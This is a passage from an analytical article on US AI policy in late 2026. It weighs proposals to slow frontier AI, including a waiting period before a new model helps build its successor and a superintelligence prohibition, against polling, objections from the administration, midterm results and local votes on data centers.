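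Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, enough time for a company that builds a new model every six months to build three. But the power to issue emergency orders halting dangerous models would take effect almost immediately. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027 in the November midterm elections, but a bill would ordinarily still need President Trump's signature.

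### How much a waiting period would slow AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law with a more specific speed limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls for risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and government power over the pace of frontier AI development, including the power to block risky training.

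The speed limit is a wait before a company may use a much stronger new model to help build its successor. Amodei suggests that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted, citing Reuters, that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a far shorter wait of 14 days.

A 90-day wait wouldn't delay the next model by 90 days, because the company's staff and older models could keep working on it. Suppose that the next model takes 240 days to build with the help of older models, or 180 days if the newest model helps from the start. During a 90-day wait, the company finishes 90/240 of the work, or 37.5%. The newest model then helps with the remaining 62.5%, which takes 112.5 days. The total is 202.5 days, so the wait has added 22.5 days. In general:

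delay = wait × (1 − time with the newest model / time without it)

With the same numbers, a 60-day wait would add 15 days and a 14-day wait would add 3.5. But if the newest model made the work four times as fast, a 90-day wait would add 67.5 days. The rule would slow research only a little while people do most of it, and much more as AI takes over. That fits the rule's purpose, which is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

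According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In the first example above, Anthropic's delay would add more time than the 90-day wait. But a voluntary delay is easy to reverse and doesn't bind competitors.

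### Going further than a slowdown

Some people think slowing AI isn't enough. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The reasons it gives range from the loss of people's economic role, freedom and control to possible human extinction. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

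The prohibition applies to only one kind of AI, and it is a pause in the sense used here because it has conditions for ending. The statement also says that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity. Someone who took "AI" to mean the whole technology could sign the statement and still tell CBS that they want AI slowed but not stopped.

The second condition gives public opinion a direct role, since a poll would be an obvious way to measure buy-in. But the statement sets no threshold, and the earlier results on wording suggest that whether a poll met one could depend on the question asked. Stanciuc reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence.

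Another argument for going further is that the companies calling for caution are also speeding AI up. Amodei's strategy is a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts responsible practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that racing ahead to set an example is a bad deal if even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", particularly since a company can also do so from second place.

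Amodei gives three reasons against stopping or pausing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. His disagreement with those who want a prohibition is therefore largely about the third reason. Someone who doubts that anyone currently knows how to build superintelligence safely will consider a 90-day wait irrelevant. Leicht worries instead that developers might resume after a pause in a worse position than when they stopped.

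### The case against slowing

President Trump's main objection is that a slowdown would help China. He called fears of AI a "hoax" in September and has since softened his tone, but he still opposes strict rules. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

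Trump's administration has nevertheless pressed companies to accept outside checks. Eleven days after the CBS poll came out, he and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Audits fit the president's stated position because companies agreed to them and they don't by themselves delay anything.

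Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models whose outputs they could train on and worse algorithms to steal. This is a good reply to the claim that China would continue at full speed, but it doesn't fully answer Trump. If Chinese companies get only part of their progress from American work, a US slowdown will slow them less than American companies, and the American lead will shrink. Amodei's answer is to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking a safety agreement with its government. Whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead then depends on how large that lead is and how well the restrictions work.

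David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes rules to benefit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. This is a real danger of rules like these, because a large company can more easily afford auditors and embedded evaluators than a startup can.

Critics who want stronger regulation share the suspicion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Sacks rejects the plan because of the company's interest, while Karpf doubts for the same reason that the industry should regulate itself.

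The details of the November plan count somewhat against Sacks. Its waiting period would most burden companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits because they comply with federal rules. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress better supports the suspicion of self-interest. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill would make it even harder to block a dangerous model. That would benefit Anthropic by keeping the rules weak for everyone, whereas the usual worry is that rules will burden smaller rivals.

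### Who people want to act

In polls, more people support outside oversight of AI companies than trust any particular group to carry it out. In the September survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% backed independent safety standards, 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders, and 91% said it is important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Someone with all three views would have little reason to be satisfied with a voluntary 14-day wait.

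A coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies made a similar argument to the Senate two days before the CBS poll. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits. It called these the minimum and said that federal law should leave states free to go further.

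The public has no strong preference for either party on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trust the Republican Party more and 39% trust neither. Most of the rest trust both equally, so more than half favor neither party. Ortutay and Sanders report that even among people who identify with a party, only about half say it is the better one on AI. Adults disapprove of Trump's handling of AI by 67% to 31%.

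Adults also have a clearer view of what the government should aim for than of who should lead it. Far more give high priority to human control of AI than to competing with China. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans prioritize human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she doesn't see why China's actions should stop Americans from being "more humane about it".

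In the spring, 65% of adults said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including many who were optimistic about the technology. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country held this view, as did 83% of those who expected a very negative one. Asked who should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure. Those who chose the federal government don't necessarily want Congress to override state laws, because the federal government can lead while states add their own rules. All three of the main bills in Congress take that approach.

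Many people want regulation but don't expect it to work. CBS News reported in *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* that two thirds of adults in May doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Most Democrats and independents had this doubt, while Republicans were about evenly divided. The doubt could weaken support for a particular bill, especially one that gives a federal agency as much discretion as the SAFE AI Act would.

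### Whether these opinions are shallow

People can say "slow down" in a survey without giving anything up. Skeptics can reasonably object that people haven't thought much about AI policy, or that they would change their minds if they had to sacrifice something.

People's general opinions of AI are steadier than the first objection implies. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same people again, their answers about AI's expected impact were almost as stable as their reports of how often they used it. The correlations between interviews were 0.64 for expected impact and 0.66 for use, although some people's use will have changed in between. The center didn't publish a correlation for its question on regulation, and people whose view of AI is stable may still change their minds about a licensing law.

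The objection about tradeoffs is harder to dismiss. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards mentioned slower development, but that would be a benefit to the 77% of respondents who wanted companies to slow down or pause. The standards had 86% support, so even if all of those respondents supported them, another 9% of the sample must have too. That means at least 39% of the remaining respondents, who hadn't asked for slower AI development, accepted it in exchange for safety.

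That trade-off is still vague, because the poll didn't ask respondents whether they would accept a later cancer treatment or lower returns on their pension. Results vary when pollsters name a downside. A large majority accepted later breakthroughs in the Axios Harris poll, but caution led only narrowly in the Napolitan poll, where the downside was possibly losing the lead to China. The desire for caution seems real, but support for any one law could fall considerably once opponents start talking about its downsides.

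### The midterm elections

An opinion can also be sincere and stable without affecting how people vote. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes AI as a newly prominent issue in the midterm elections of 3 November, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Yet AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

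That is what one would expect if voters saw little difference between the parties on AI. A voter who badly wants AI slowed has no reason to switch parties over it if both seem equally unreliable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a related pattern in the spring, when it asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the largest share for any area. The midterm results are therefore weak evidence that people don't care about AI, since voters may have had no clear way to vote on it.

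Transformer also judged that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, that groups favoring safety did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Campaign groups can influence lawmakers even without deciding many races, because a candidate who expects money and advertising from one side may avoid offending it. But Democrats won widely that day for many reasons, so a group that backed mostly Democrats would have looked successful whatever voters thought of AI.

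### The votes on data centers

Voters did have a direct say on data center construction. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict it, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These results help to answer the objection that people won't act on their opinions about AI. Some voters were willing to turn away a data center even though their town risked losing construction work and tax revenue. But the votes are poor evidence about how fast people want frontier AI to develop. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Voters who want AI to develop quickly could oppose a data center for any of these reasons, and a town's need for money could lead others to support one even if they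 want AI slowed.

The towns weren't a random sample of the country, either, because measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. And the industry could lose 40 votes by narrow margins, so the number of measures that passed is weak evidence of the share of people who oppose data centers.

A local ban would not necessarily slow AI either. If a company needs ten sites and has 50 suitable towns to choose from, it can lose votes in 20 of them and still build everything it planned. Refusals would limit computing power only if they became common enough to cause a shortage of sites or long delays. Even then, the effect on frontier models would be uncertain, because data centers also run existing chatbots and ordinary internet services, and a company short of computing power could cut back on those first. A statewide vote on a waiting period or on approval before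 release would be a much better test, since voters would be deciding about AI development itself.
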